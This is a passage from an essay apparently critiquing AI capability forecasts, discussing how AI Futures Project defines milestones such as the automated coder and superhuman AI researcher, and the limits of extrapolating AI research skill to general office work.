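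Kwa's formula lets us quantify the objection. Under the middle assumptions in the rough calculation above, AI would do 90% of AI research tasks by the start of 2029, 99% by autumn 2031 and 99.9% by spring 2034. Nothing special happens at any of these points, but the forecast date for "full automation" can move by five years depending on which one the forecaster chooses.

AI Futures Project responds by dropping the word AGI and defining several more precise milestones. It defines two of these, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, by a choice a company would make between its staff and its AI. The company would have to weigh all the AI's weaknesses and strengths, so these definitions work even if its abilities are very uneven. Unlike a horizon of 167 hours, they also describe something people care about directly.

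The reply works for narrow milestones such as the automated coder. A company is unlikely to face such a stark choice, but forecasters can ask people about smaller versions of it. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Repeating that question every few months would give forecasters a trend towards the milestone, though respondents don't actually have to give anything up.

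The reply is less convincing for the later milestones, which the group defines by comparing AI with people. One is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project says its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, and METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Dating that milestone therefore requires assuming that gains in AI research skill will carry over to law, management and all other office work, which has not been tested in any of these models.
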